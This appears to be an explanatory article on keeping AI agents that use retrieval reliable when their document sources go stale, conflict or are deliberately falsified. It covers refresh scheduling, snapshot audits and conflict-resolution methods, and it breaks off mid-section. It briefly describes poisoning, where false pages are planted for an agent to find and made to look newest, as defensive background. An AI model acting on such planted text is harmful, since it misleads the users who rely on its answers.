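# Keeping AI agents reliable when their knowledge sources change or conflict

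## What an agent relies on, and what it means for it to be robust

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that answers questions or carries out tasks for people. Many agents draw on material that the model did not learn in training, such as company documents, web pages, notes saved from earlier sessions and the output of other software. This material changes while the agent is in use. Pages go out of date, two documents give different figures for the same thing, and sometimes someone deliberately adds false information. Keeping an agent reliable is largely a matter of coping with such changes, and an incident at Amazon in March 2026 shows how little it can take for things to go wrong.

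Amazon's retail website and app failed several times in early March. In the longest outage, on March 5, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Amazon later wrote that in one of the incidents, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company nevertheless calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and attributes the damage to a user error and to systems that let the error spread further than it should have. It also says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

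Amazon wrote the post to rebut reporting by the Financial Times. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), in Fortune, says the newspaper had reported on internal briefs that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the newspaper saw two versions of one document, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting where engineers were to discuss it. CNBC, also working from internal documents, reported a plan for "controlled friction" in changes to the most critical retail systems. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools, and says that the Financial Times corrected part of its first report. The two accounts may differ partly because they cover different periods. The deleted line concerned a pattern going back to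 the third quarter of 2025, whereas Amazon's post is about a few outages within one week.

It is unknown how many orders Amazon lost because of the wiki page. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives reported losses of 120,000 orders on March 2 and 6.3 million on March 5, but Amazon did not identify which outage the wiki had a part in. It is also unclear how much the tool did by itself. Amazon's page has "an AI tool" where Roytburg, quoting the same post, has "an agent". The only evidence of the wiki's role is a sentence or so from Amazon, which has an obvious interest in how people read it. Still, the sequence Amazon describes is plausible and quite ordinary. A page went out of date, a tool drew a conclusion from it, a person acted on the conclusion, and nothing after that limited the harm. Whether AI "caused" the outage depends mostly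 on which of those steps one calls the cause.

### The loop, and where the knowledge sits

Suppose an agent handles customer service for a shoe shop that takes returns within 30 days. A customer asks whether she can still return a pair she ordered on May 3.

The agent first searches the shop's documents for passages related to the customer's question. Software has already cut the documents into short passages, and a small model (an embedding model) has turned each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The embedding model turns the question into a list of numbers too, and the software puts the passages with the closest lists into the language model's input along with the question. The language model then writes an answer or acts, for instance by issuing a refund. Answering from passages found by a search is called retrieval-augmented generation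 (RAG). In *RARE*'s experiments (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the passages were about 600 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the model received the three closest. The search matches passages by subject, and an old returns policy is on the same subject as the policy that replaced it, so the search may well find the old one.

As a last step, some agents save facts to memory, a store that lasts from one session to the next. They later retrieve these facts much as they retrieve documents. Our agent might save the note "customer can return the shoes until June 2". If the note is wrong, the mistake stays in memory after the conversation ends, and the agent will find it among its evidence next time.

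That makes four places where the agent's knowledge sits, and they change in quite different ways.

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state without reading anything. This knowledge is stored in the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. For example, the model may have learned that shops commonly allow 30 days for returns. Its parametric knowledge doesn't change until a developer trains the model further or replaces it.

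The document collection holds the shop's own policy page. People edit it, usually for other people to read, and the agent often searches a copy that lags behind the original.

Agent memory holds the note about June 2. The agent wrote that note itself, so there may be no page that a human editor would think to correct.

Tools are programs that the agent can call, such as the order system that accepts or refuses a return. The agent relies on both a tool's description, which explains how to call it, and the tool's output. Either can change without warning to the agent.

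Everything except the weights counts as an external knowledge source. When the shop's manager cuts the returns period to 14 days, she will probably edit the policy page and have someone reconfigure the order system. The weights and the note about June 2 will not change.

### Stale, conflicting and falsified sources

Three troubles can befall these sources, and it is easy to run them together because the symptom, a wrong answer, is the same.

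A source is stale when its content was true at the time of writing but no longer is. Staleness is hard to notice because a stale page may show no sign of being wrong. The Amazon wiki page was presumably accurate once, if the company's account is right, and an agent that finds only the old page has no conflicting source to compare it with.

An agent can see that its sources conflict if it retrieves both sides, but the disagreement alone does not show which side is wrong, or whether either is. In *Conflicts in Texts*, a survey of research on contradictory information, Liu and Roth (2025) give the example of a search for George Washington's occupation. One passage describes the first president of the United States and another describes an American jazz trombonist born in 1907. Both are correct, because the question does not specify which George Washington it means. Liu and Roth argue that a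 system should ask the user what she means when the question is ambiguous, weigh the evidence when sources contradict each other on facts, and set out several views when the dispute is one of opinion.

A falsified source contains something that its author knew to be untrue and wrote for the agent to find, an attack known as poisoning. Preferring the newest page is a sensible remedy for stale text, but it does not reliably guard against poisoning because an attacker can easily make the false page the newest.

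These problems overlap. When both versions of a page are available, a stale page conflicts with its replacement, and a forged page conflicts with the genuine one.

### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

Researchers use the term knowledge conflict for a disagreement within what a model has learned, within what it has retrieved, or between the two. Liu and Roth give examples of all three in their survey, although they group them differently.

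Retrieved text can contradict what a model learned in training. For example, a model may have learned that Andy Jassy runs Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, while the retrieved passage names Matt Garman, who took over in June 2024. Updated information is a common source of such conflicts because the model's weights don't update when facts change.

Retrieved texts can also contradict each other. One study in the survey searched Google for answers to factual questions and found conflicting evidence for 25% of them. Each question had a single right answer, so the trombonist's problem does not explain the figure.

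Finally, a model can contradict itself. Researchers have gotten different answers from a model by rewording the same question. This complicates the first kind of conflict, because what the model "already knows" may depend on the wording.

### What robustness requires

An agent with perfect sources could give right answers while believing anything put in front of it, so right answers alone don't make an agent robust. Zeng and colleagues offer a more useful criterion. They first ask the model each question without documents, and the result determines what they require next.

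- If the model answers correctly unaided, it must go on answering correctly whatever the search brings back, including wrong or irrelevant passages.
- If it cannot answer unaided, it must answer correctly when it gets a correct passage. Otherwise it must decline, and not make something up.

To score this, they vary the question and the document. They change the question by introducing typos, substituting synonyms, altering the grammar or adding something irrelevant. The model receives the original document, a version translated into another language and back (which changes the wording but keeps the answer), a version with the answer removed, or whatever a real search returns. Each combination scores 1 if the system does what the criterion requires and 0 if it does not, and overall robustness is the average over all combinations.

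On 6,000 questions about company filings, economic surveys and American housing programmes, nine models behaved as required between 42% and 57% of the time. Seven of them did worst when the document was changed and the other two did worst with real search results, although the abstract calls changes to the document "consistently" the weakest point. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current ones would perform. The marking could also have let wrong answers through. When an answer did not match the key word for word, the software accepted it if an embedding model rated the two texts as similar enough. Such a model can rate two sentences as very similar when they differ only in a figure, and the test was full of financial figures.

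A more important limitation is that none of the deliberate changes to the documents inserts a false answer. A real search may happen to return last year's figure, but the scores mostly measure how steady a system is when the wording changes or the answer is missing. The definition also requires a system to keep a correct answer when a passage contradicts it.

The second half of the criterion is also harder to meet than it looks. The tool at Amazon was very unlikely to know the company's internal procedures from training, so it should have declined to answer unless it had a correct passage. But it had an outdated passage that seemed to contain the answer. An agent can notice when a page doesn't address the question, but it needs information beyond the page's text, even if only a date, to notice that the page is outdated.

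### Adaptability, and why it pulls the other way

Robustness alone would favour a rather stubborn agent. The other thing one wants is adaptability, which means taking up a true change promptly and completely. Promptness is a matter of how long the agent goes on giving the old answer after the world has changed. Completeness concerns everything else that depended on the old fact. An agent that now quotes 14 days to new customers, and still tells the customer from May that she has until June 2, has taken up half the change. (The new policy overturns her note without mentioning it, which makes this an implicit conflict.)

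Suppose the manager really has cut the returns period from 30 days to 14, for existing orders as well as new ones. The agent has 30 days in its memory and would also guess 30 days from its training. When it retrieves the policy page and finds 14, it should switch to 14.

Now suppose the policy has not changed. The page with 14 days is a draft the manager rejected, or it belongs to a sister shop, or a prankster wrote it. The agent again has 30 days in memory and 14 on the page, but this time it should stay with 30.

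The two demands are compatible in principle. The first half of the robustness criterion protects only correct answers, and in the first case "30 days" stopped being correct when the manager changed the policy. The second half therefore applies, and the agent should take the new figure from the page. But whoever runs the test can sort the cases this way because they have the answer key. The agent does not, and if it has only its memory and the page, it cannot tell the two cases apart.

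Suppose an agent retrieves 100 pages that contradict what it has in memory, of which 80 report true changes and 20 are wrong (the figures are invented). The agent makes 20 mistakes if it believes every page and 80 if it believes none. If it believes 90 of them chosen at random, it makes 26 mistakes on average, missing 8 true changes and accepting 18 false ones. Random scepticism therefore leads to more mistakes here than believing every page. It would do better if most of the pages were false, and could do better if a false page did far more harm than a missed update, as a forged one might. If a share p of the contradicting pages are right and the agent believes a share a of them at random, its error rate is p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a, and changing a reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other.

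Some of the studies that Liu and Roth survey found that real models stuck to what they had memorised, while others found that they followed the retrieved text.

The agent can also decline to answer, or pass the question to a person. That avoids both mistakes, but the customer still does not know whether she can return her shoes, and an agent that does this at every contradiction is not much use to the shop. To do better, the agent has to check something that differs between the two cases, such as who edited the page and when, or whether the order system will accept a return on day 20.

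## Refreshing a document collection and testing the result

The agent searches a copy of the shop's documents. To refresh that copy, software has to read the originals and turn them into searchable passages again. This takes money and computing time, so someone has to decide how often to do it. That person also needs a way to tell whether a refresh has made the agent's answers better or worse, because a refresh that brings up the right page for one question can bring up the wrong page for another.

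### How often to refresh

Much of the theory of refreshing a document collection comes from work on search engines, which also rely on a copy of pages that other people edit. Cho and Garcia-Molina's *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* treats the changes to a page as a Poisson process, meaning that they come at random moments, independently of each other, at a fixed average rate.

Suppose a page changes r times a day on average, and the software refreshes its copy every I days. Just after a refresh the copy is current. It is still current t days later if no change has come in the meantime, which has probability e^(−rt). Averaging this over the interval from 0 to I gives the share of the time that the copy is current, or its freshness:

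freshness = (1 − e^(−rI)) / (rI)

The share of time a copy is current depends only on the product rI, the number of changes expected between two refreshes. If a page changes once a month on average and the software refreshes it monthly, rI is 1 and the copy is current only 63% of the time. Weekly refreshes raise that to 89% and daily ones to 98%. Keeping the copy current 80% of the time requires refreshing it about twice as often as the page changes.

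Cho and Garcia-Molina tested whether real pages behave like this by downloading about 720,000 pages from 270 popular websites every day for four months in 1999. The gaps between changes fitted the model well. Because they visited each page only once a day, they could not tell whether it had changed more than once that day, and four months was too short to learn much about pages that rarely change. A company's internal documents may behave differently from pages on popular websites in 1999.

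Their more surprising result is about dividing refreshes among pages. Take two pages, one that changes nine times a day and one that changes once a day, and suppose there is only one refresh a day to spend. Most people would probably spend it on the page that changes more. Putting the numbers into the formula shows why that is a mistake:

| Use of the one daily refresh | Fast page current | Slow page current | Mean freshness |
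|---|---|---|---|
| All on the slow page | 0 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Alternating between the pages | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Nine to one in favour of the fast page | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All on the fast page | 0.11 | 0 | 0.06 |

Refreshing the copy of the fast-changing page achieves little because a new copy stays current for less than three hours on average, compared with a day for the slow-changing page.

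When more refreshes are available, the fast page is worth refreshing too. At ten refreshes a day, the best split is about seven for the fast page and three for the slow one, which gives a mean freshness of 0.71. An even split gives 0.69, and a split in proportion to the rates of change, nine to one, gives 0.63. Cho and Garcia-Molina prove that the even split beats the proportional one whenever pages change at different rates. For a collection of 100 million web pages with an average of one refresh a month, they estimate a freshness of 0.12 for the proportional rule, 0.57 for the even one and 0.62 for the best possible schedule. The even rule therefore gets most of the benefit, and using it doesn't require knowing how often each page changes.

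Freshness alone is not a good reason to give up on fast-changing pages, because it counts a copy that is a minute behind the same as one that is a year behind, and a corrected comma the same as a new price. If the aim is to minimise how far behind the copies are, the best schedule refreshes fast-changing pages slightly more often than slow-changing ones.

The result also assumes that all pages matter equally. In a shop, the page that changes nine times a day might be the stock list, which customers ask about constantly. Cho and Garcia-Molina don't settle this case, but they report a preliminary finding that a page twice as important should get more refreshes, though not necessarily twice as many. In the two-page example, if the whole refresh must go to one page, it should go to the faster-changing one when customers ask about it more than 5.7 times as often as the other. *Optimal Crawling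 Strategies for Web Search Engines* accounts for such differences with a measure called embarrassment, which is how often someone clicks on a search result and finds that it is incorrect. The equivalent for an agent would be how often it answers a customer from an outdated passage, perhaps weighted by how serious the mistake is.

Changes also come in bursts. When a sale starts, the shop may edit its prices, delivery times and returns policy within an hour and then leave them alone for weeks. For a given number of changes a year, bursts keep the copy current for more of the time than the formula predicts, because once one edit has made the copy outdated, further edits before the next refresh add no outdated time. But the errors then fall on the days when the shop has the most customers. If someone updates a page every Monday at nine, the operator can schedule a refresh for five past nine and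 doesn't need a random model.

### Polling, change notices and expiry dates

So far the software has been polling, or revisiting pages on its own schedule without knowing whether they have changed. Alternatively, the system that holds the originals can send a notice whenever someone edits a page. This is often practical for a company's own documents, and if the notices always arrived, there would be little need for a refresh schedule. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) argues that assuming reliable notices is too optimistic, at least on the web. A false notice wastes only one refresh, but without polling, a missed notice can leave the copy out of date indefinitely. It seems sensible to use notices for speed and to poll occasionally for the changes they miss.

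An operator can also give each kind of content a time to live (TTL), after which the software must fetch it again. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) tested such a system on a simulated company that manages software licences. Records of who holds which licence expired after one day, prices after seven and contract terms after thirty. The simulator wrote every change to a ledger, so the researchers could look up the right answer for any day.

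The ledger let them separate stale answers from other wrong ones. They counted an answer as a freshness error if it was wrong on the day of the question but would have been right when the system last refreshed the data behind it. On 180 questions, they found 7 freshness errors with a copy built one day earlier, 4 with a copy built 14 days earlier, and 4 with a copy built 28 days earlier. The age of the original copy hardly mattered because the system kept replacing expired items. When they switched off scheduled refreshing, errors rose from 4 to 45 with the 28-day-old copy and did not change with the one-day-old copy.

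It is unsurprising that refreshing data keeps it current, and this test covered only one system running on invented data. But the analysis does show that rI, the expiry period multiplied by the rate of change, is the right thing to adjust, because the amount of stale data the agent meets depends on it. Singh and colleagues also point out that the documents are not the only copies of the data. A company may store totals it calculated earlier, and refreshing the documents does not update them.

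### When the old version is still there

A refresh removes an old policy from the collection only if someone edited or deleted the original. If the manager saves the 14-day policy as a new file and forgets to remove the old one, the refreshed collection will contain both. Searching by similarity alone doesn't show which one is in force. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) illustrates this with a policy that changes from 30 days to 60.

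Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, measured how outdated documents affect answers. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from 2024 and used a small model to pick out edits that changed a fact, not just the wording. A language model then turned each edit into a question with a current answer and an outdated one. This produced 96,124 questions and 219,463 documents, including both old and new versions of the articles. They tested on 10,000 of the questions.

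Ouyang and colleagues found that an ordinary keyword search returned a current passage in its first five results for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. When they made the search favour recent documents, outdated passages appeared for only 50% of questions, but current ones also fell to 70%, presumably because some old pages are still correct. Searches with embedding models also returned outdated passages, and the models that were better at finding current passages were also better at finding outdated ones.

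To see what the language model does with such results, they gave it one current passage and two irrelevant ones, then added an outdated passage. They included the current date and each passage's date in the prompt, and instructed the model to prefer the most current information.

| Model | Correct, before and after adding the outdated passage | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% → 80.8% | 4.3% → 14.6% |
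| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% → 68.5% | 4.9% → 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% → 53.7% | 4.1% → 19.9% |

In the remaining cases the models declined to answer. Irrelevant passages did much less harm. Increasing their number from two to six lowered the largest model's accuracy by less than half a point.

The order of the passages also affected accuracy, but the effect differed between models. The table shows results with passages sorted by relevance. Llama 70B got 88.0% right with the newest passages first and 74.4% with the oldest first. Qwen did better with the oldest first, getting 61.7% right compared with 40.8% with the newest first. An operator who has found a good order for one model therefore shouldn't assume it will suit another.

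These models are small or old by current standards. The outdated passages were also earlier versions of the same article, so they were nearly identical to the current ones, whereas real outdated material comes from many places. Still, giving the models the dates and an instruction to use them often didn't help.

A later study, *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026), suggests why. The researchers collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had changed. The "poisoning" comes from documents that were once correct, not from planted ones. They used only questions that a model answered correctly by itself, then gave it a single outdated document and asked again. This reproduces a search that finds the old version and misses the new one.

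When the prompt didn't say what to do with the document, Llama abandoned the right answer in 30% of cases and Qwen in 37%, on about 50 questions each. When the prompt told them to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. The second pair of figures is less alarming because the models were following instructions. But operators do write such instructions so that an agent will use new information, and the same instructions make it give up right answers for old ones. Newer models do this too. When given one outdated document, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right unaided.

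Ahmed and colleagues then took 50 cases where an official source showed when the old guidance stopped applying. They kept the document the same and changed only the stated date of the question, so that the guidance was sometimes still in force and sometimes not. Given only the dates, the models changed their answers only slightly. If the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen 72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. Llama 70B switched in 47 cases when this information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. The smaller models improved less.

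A publication date shows when a document was written but not whether it is still in force, since a document from 2019 may still apply when one from last month does not. For the shop, a note on the old policy page, such as "replaced on June 1 by the 14-day policy", is therefore likely to help the model more than a publication date, provided someone writes the note and it is accurate.

Without such notes, an operator can still sort the search results by date before the model sees them. Ahmed and colleagues tried this with one current and two outdated documents per question. Sorting reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. The gain was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push an outdated document to the top.

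Deleting every old version can remove facts that people need, even if it looks simpler. *NuggetIndex* (2026) tested this on questions about facts that change over time. Keeping only the latest snapshot of the documents cut answers with inconsistent facts to 0.1%, but the search then found none of the facts that the questions needed. People also ask about the past, and sometimes they need an old version. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives the example of a programmer who asks whether a function is stable in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a software platform. An ordinary search also returns pages for versions 14 and 16, and the function's status differs between versions. VersionRAG's system tracks which text belongs to which version and searches accordingly. It answered 90% of questions about versioned documents correctly, against 58% for ordinary RAG.

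HoH and the 317 cases can't be used to estimate how often these problems occur in practice, because their creators deliberately chose facts that had changed. *Still Fresh?* (2026) compares the documentation of some software projects in October 2024 and October 2025, and finds that the later version still supports answers to 202 of 203 questions. The ranking of search methods also stayed much the same. The answers themselves may have changed, but a year of editing evidently doesn't always make a collection useless. Outdated passages can make individual answers badly wrong while affecting only a small share of all answers.

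### Testing a refreshed collection before release

If only a few questions are affected, the errors can easily go unnoticed in an average score. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) has 500 questions and about 500,000 synthetic documents from an imaginary company, including misfiled documents and near-copies that differ in some fact. Twenty of the questions are about conflicting information, so a system that got all of them wrong would lose 4 percentage points overall.

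The obvious precaution is to rerun a fixed set of important questions after each change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends doing this after any major update to the documents or a change of model or prompt. The operator compares the new outputs with the old ones to find new factual errors or leaks of sensitive data, but the wording doesn't have to match.

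The answer key goes out of date too, because "30 days" is no longer the right answer once the shop changes its policy. *RAG Meets Temporal Graphs* (2025) deals with this by splitting the questions. Its collection has 384 documents from 2020 to 2023 and 96 from 2024. The system answers the old questions on the old collection, the same questions on the enlarged collection, and then new questions that need the 2024 documents. A drop between the first two scores shows that the new documents changed answers that should have stayed the same, and the last score shows whether the system can use the new documents.

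Developers can also test a system without an answer key by deliberately changing the documents and checking that the answers change accordingly. *When Knowledge Changes* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) takes this approach, which software engineers call metamorphic testing. Reformatting an irrelevant document should leave the answer the same, changing a figure should change the answer to match, and removing the evidence should lead the system to say that it is unsure. Kim and colleagues defined 11 types of change and applied them more than 28,000 times across five sets of questions. The systems did not respond as expected in 4.9% to 10.2% of cases, depending on the set.

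Their check was also much better at spotting faults than RAGAS, a popular tool that uses a language model to grade answers. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed faults and false alarms, it scored at least 0.927, while the best RAGAS measure scored 0.570. A likely reason is that one of the things RAGAS measures is whether the retrieved passages support the answer, and an outdated passage can support an outdated answer. Fixing the faults was harder. Retrieving more passages, using a stronger model and reordering the results, all combined, repaired 43.1% of them overall and only 10.2% in one of the five sets.

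Metamorphic tests show how a system reacts to changes that the tester made up, but finding out what an actual refresh did requires comparing the answers before and after it. Randomness makes that comparison harder to interpret. *RAGOps* (2025) notes that both the search and the language model can behave differently from one run to the next. An answer that changes after a refresh might therefore have changed without it.

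### The Snapshot Compatibility Audit

In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) propose a Snapshot Compatibility Audit to separate answer changes caused by a document refresh from ordinary noise. A snapshot is the system together with one fixed state of its documents. The audit runs every question twice on the old snapshot and twice on the new one. It measures how often two answers from the same snapshot disagree, which is the ordinary noise, and how often answers from different snapshots disagree. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives the excess answer churn.

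In the shop, suppose the agent answers "30 days" twice before the refresh and "14 days" twice after it. Every old answer disagrees with every new one, and there is no disagreement within either snapshot, so the excess churn for this question is 1, the maximum. Suppose instead that after the refresh it answers "30 days" once and "14 days" once. The two old answers agree and the two new ones don't, so disagreement within snapshots averages 50%. Disagreement between snapshots is also 50%, because two of the four pairs of an old and a new answer disagree. The excess is therefore 0, and this question gives no evidence that the refresh changed anything beyond the noise.

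Ning and Li tried the audit on 400 questions from Natural Questions, a standard collection of questions that people typed into Google. The documents came from FineWeb, a large collection of web text that an earlier project had divided into seven parts. The old snapshot covered one part, and the new one covered all seven. Everything else stayed fixed, including the model (DeepSeek's V4-Flash) and the number of documents it received (eight). A language model judged whether two answers meant the same thing, without being shown which snapshot they came from or the right answer.

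Answers disagreed in meaning 21.125% of the time between snapshots and 10.875% of the time within the same snapshot, so the excess churn was 10.25 percentage points. Someone who asked each question only once per snapshot would have attributed about twice as much change to the new documents as they caused. Comparing wording instead of meaning adds far more noise. Answers then differed 81.2% of the time between snapshots and 74.8% of the time within them, an excess of 6.4 points.

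Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Of 800 before-and-after comparisons, 46 went from matching the answer key to not matching it and 34 went the other way, so these changes mostly cancelled out. In another 155, the answer changed but neither version matched the key, so accuracy was unaffected.

On 40 of the 400 questions, the system gave one answer both times on the old snapshot and another answer both times on the new one. Ning and Li call these stable flips, and they account for 10.00 of the 10.25 points of churn. Some were improvements. When asked who plays Jill Bigelow in the television series *Line of Duty*, the system said it did not know on the old snapshot and correctly named Polly Walker on the new one. Its answer for Darth Vader's Star Destroyer changed from the right ship, the Devastator, to the wrong one, the Executor. A question about the first three horses in the Grand National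 gave no year, and the answer changed from the 2013 result to the 2019 result.

Such examples explain why Ning and Li don't treat churn as a measure of harm. An operator can use it to find which answers changed, but a person still has to check whether they improved.

The contrast with accuracy would probably be less sharp with a better way of marking. The study marked an answer as correct only if all of it matched the key after some tidying, so a right answer with a few extra words could fail. By this standard, only about 15% of the answers on the larger collection were correct, slightly fewer than when the model answered without documents. In 35 of the 40 stable flips, none of the four answers matched the key. A more lenient marker might well have recognised some of those flips as gains or losses.

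The effect was much smaller on 200 trivia questions from TriviaQA. Excess churn in meaning was 2.125 points, there were 5 stable flips, and accuracy rose by 1.25 points. With a larger DeepSeek model on 100 of the Natural Questions, the churn was 8.75 points and accuracy rose by 3 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Answers changed in all three tests, whether accuracy went up or down, but how much they changed depended heavily on the questions. No human checked the judgments, but when Ning and Li had an OpenAI model repeat some of them, it agreed with the original judge on 96% of pairs.

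For someone refreshing a company wiki, the main limitation is that the experiment enlarged a collection rather than updating its pages over time. The collection grew from one part to seven in a single fixed order. On average, the eight documents retrieved from the small collection and the eight from the large one shared only about one document. A nightly refresh would normally change the results far less. All the answers came from DeepSeek models, and the system searched only once before answering. An agent that searches repeatedly might correct a bad result or build on it.

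In a real refresh, unlike in the experiment, some answers are supposed to change, so the operator also needs to separate the questions that the update affects from the rest. When the shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14, she can put the questions about returns in one group and all other questions in another. In the first group, she wants to see stable flips from "30 days" to "14 days". A question that still gets "30 days" is worth checking, since the old file may still be in the collection. In the second group, a stable flip is a warning. If the agent now gives a different delivery charge and nobody changed it, she should find out which passage the answer came from before customers see it.

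## When retrieved text contradicts what the model already knows

In May 2024, someone searched Google for "cheese not sticking to pizza". Google's AI Overviews, a feature that writes an answer from the search results, suggested adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce. Digital Trends traced the advice to an 11-year-old Reddit comment that was clearly a joke.

Refreshing the documents would not have prevented this, because the comment was wrong from the start and the answer reported it accurately. Google's head of search blamed many of the errors on how the model handled jokes and sarcasm, according to Tom's Guide's *Google doubles down on AI Overviews after telling users to eat rocks*. Roytburg (2024), in *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back*, still called the advice persistent in mid-June, and 9to5Google reported that AI Overviews had started to repeat it from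 articles about the original blunder.

Pham Van and Tran (2026) write in *Don't Pick a Winner* that the model behind the answer already knew not to recommend glue. They didn't test this, but it is very likely, since few models would recommend glue without having read the comment. An agent in this position has one answer from the page and another from its parametric knowledge, and needs some way to decide between them.

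### What models do by default

Studies disagree about whether models favor retrieved text or what they already know, partly because the researchers used different kinds of documents. In many studies, researchers took questions that a model could already answer and replaced the right answer in a passage with a wrong one. In one such passage, the fashion designer Mary Quant guards the gates of heaven instead of Saint Peter. A 2021 study that used this method found that models kept their own answer in up to 75% of cases on one set of news questions, but this may only mean that the passages were unconvincing.

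*Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) took questions that models had answered wrong and gave the models a genuine document containing the right answer. The models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, though about a fifth of the time they switched to a different wrong one. They were more likely to keep their wrong answer if the document also mentioned it. Because every document was right, a model that believed everything it read would have done well, so the result doesn't show that models can tell reliable documents from unreliable ones.

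ConflictBank, also from 2024, is much larger, with 533,000 pairs of claims and evidence. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) summarises ConflictBank as finding that models were very receptive to outside evidence and preferred evidence that agreed with what they had learned, and that larger models were more susceptible to conflicts.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models false statements, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked them about the same facts. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often. A fluent paragraph supporting the false claim made all 31 models follow the text more. The wording of the question had an even larger effect in some cases. For one model, the share of memorised answers differed by 95 percentage points between a direct question and a sentence to complete that began "Of course, the capital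 of...". The results of a test that uses a single wording may therefore depend more on the wording than on the model.

None of those 31 is a leading commercial model, but text can sway stronger models too. Ahmed and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 abandoned most of its right medical answers after reading one outdated document. Triedman and Shmatikov gave nine leading models of 2025 human-written arguments on 107 contested issues, and the models changed their stance on many of them. These issues are matters of opinion, so the models weren't giving up right answers. Claude Opus 4 declined to take a position on gun control 83% of the time, but its model family declined far less often once the prompt contained any arguments, even balanced ones. Adding text can make a model more willing to answer, regardless of the text's quality.

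### Methods for settling the conflict

Developers can let the model choose between the retrieved text and its own knowledge, or they can steer it toward one of them. Many systems follow the text. Some of these use the model's knowledge only when the text doesn't address the question, and others use it to find contradictions but still answer from the text.

Context-aware decoding (CAD) goes further and amplifies the text's influence. For each word of the answer, it runs the model once with the text and once without, and compares the probabilities. If p_with and p_without are the probabilities of a given word, CAD scores that word as

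p_with × (p_with / p_without)^α

and then rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. The weight α is usually set to 1 when conflicts are likely.

Suppose that without a retrieved page, the shop's model gives "30 days" a probability of 80% and "14 days" 20%. After it reads a page that says 14 days, the probabilities become 60% and 40%, so with normal decoding it would still answer "30 days". CAD multiplies each new probability by its ratio to the old one, which is 0.75 for "30 days" and 2 for "14 days". After rescaling, "14 days" has a probability of 64%, so the model gives that answer instead.

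AdaCAD, a later version, increases α with the size of the disagreement, on the assumption that a large disagreement means the text contains something the model lacks. It sets α to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, which is 0 when they are identical and about 0.69 when they have nothing in common. In the example the divergence is only 0.02, so "30 days" would remain the most likely answer. If the page had raised the model's probability for "14 days" to 95%, α would be 0.33.

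Other methods start from the model's own knowledge. GenRead has the model write a background passage and answer from that, without reading the retrieved text. Astute RAG also has the model write down what it knows, but then combines this with the retrieved text. A developer can also train the model to choose between its own knowledge and the retrieved text by showing it many conflicts and rewarding the right answer.

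### Why one rule cannot suit every collection

Pham Van and Tran argue that all these methods share a weakness, which is that someone decides how to settle conflicts without knowing how reliable the text will be. Their argument starts from a simple scoring rule. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs one, and declining to answer scores zero. If an answer has probability q of being right, giving it earns on average

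q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

which is positive only when q is above 1/2. The agent should therefore give its most probable answer if q exceeds 1/2, and otherwise decline. The threshold depends on the costs, though. If a wrong answer about returns costs the shop four times what a right one is worth, the agent should decline unless q is above 0.8.

Now let π be the share of right answers among those that the text gives. A method that takes no account of π has the average score

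π × (its score when the text is right) + (1 − π) × (its score when the text is wrong).

In Pham Van and Tran's experiments, the plain reader is a model that gets the question and the retrieved text and may also use its own knowledge. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the plain reader scored 70.5 on right text and −63.9 on wrong text, while Astute RAG scored 40.1 and −8.4. Each method's expected score rises linearly with the share of text that is right, and both methods score 23 when that share is about 65%. The plain reader scores higher when 90% of the text is right (57 to 35), and Astute RAG scores higher when half of it is right (16 to 3).

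An operator who knew π could use Astute RAG when π is below 65% and the plain reader when it is above. Her score would follow the higher of the two methods' lines, switching where they cross. Every other possible method adds another line, and the best attainable score at each π is the highest point on any of them. Because the lines are straight, the curve of best scores is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards. A single method's line lies below this curve wherever another method does better.

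The proof is correct, but it doesn't establish how large the gap is. A method could lie half a point below the curve everywhere, which would be little reason to replace it. The proof also assumes that collections differ only in π, so that wrong text is equally misleading in all of them, which is doubtful in practice. The shop's errors may be mostly outdated prices during a sale and mostly misfiled policies in a quiet month, and a model may detect one kind more easily. Its score on wrong text then changes along with π, so the line is no longer straight.

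### Why the size of a disagreement does not settle it

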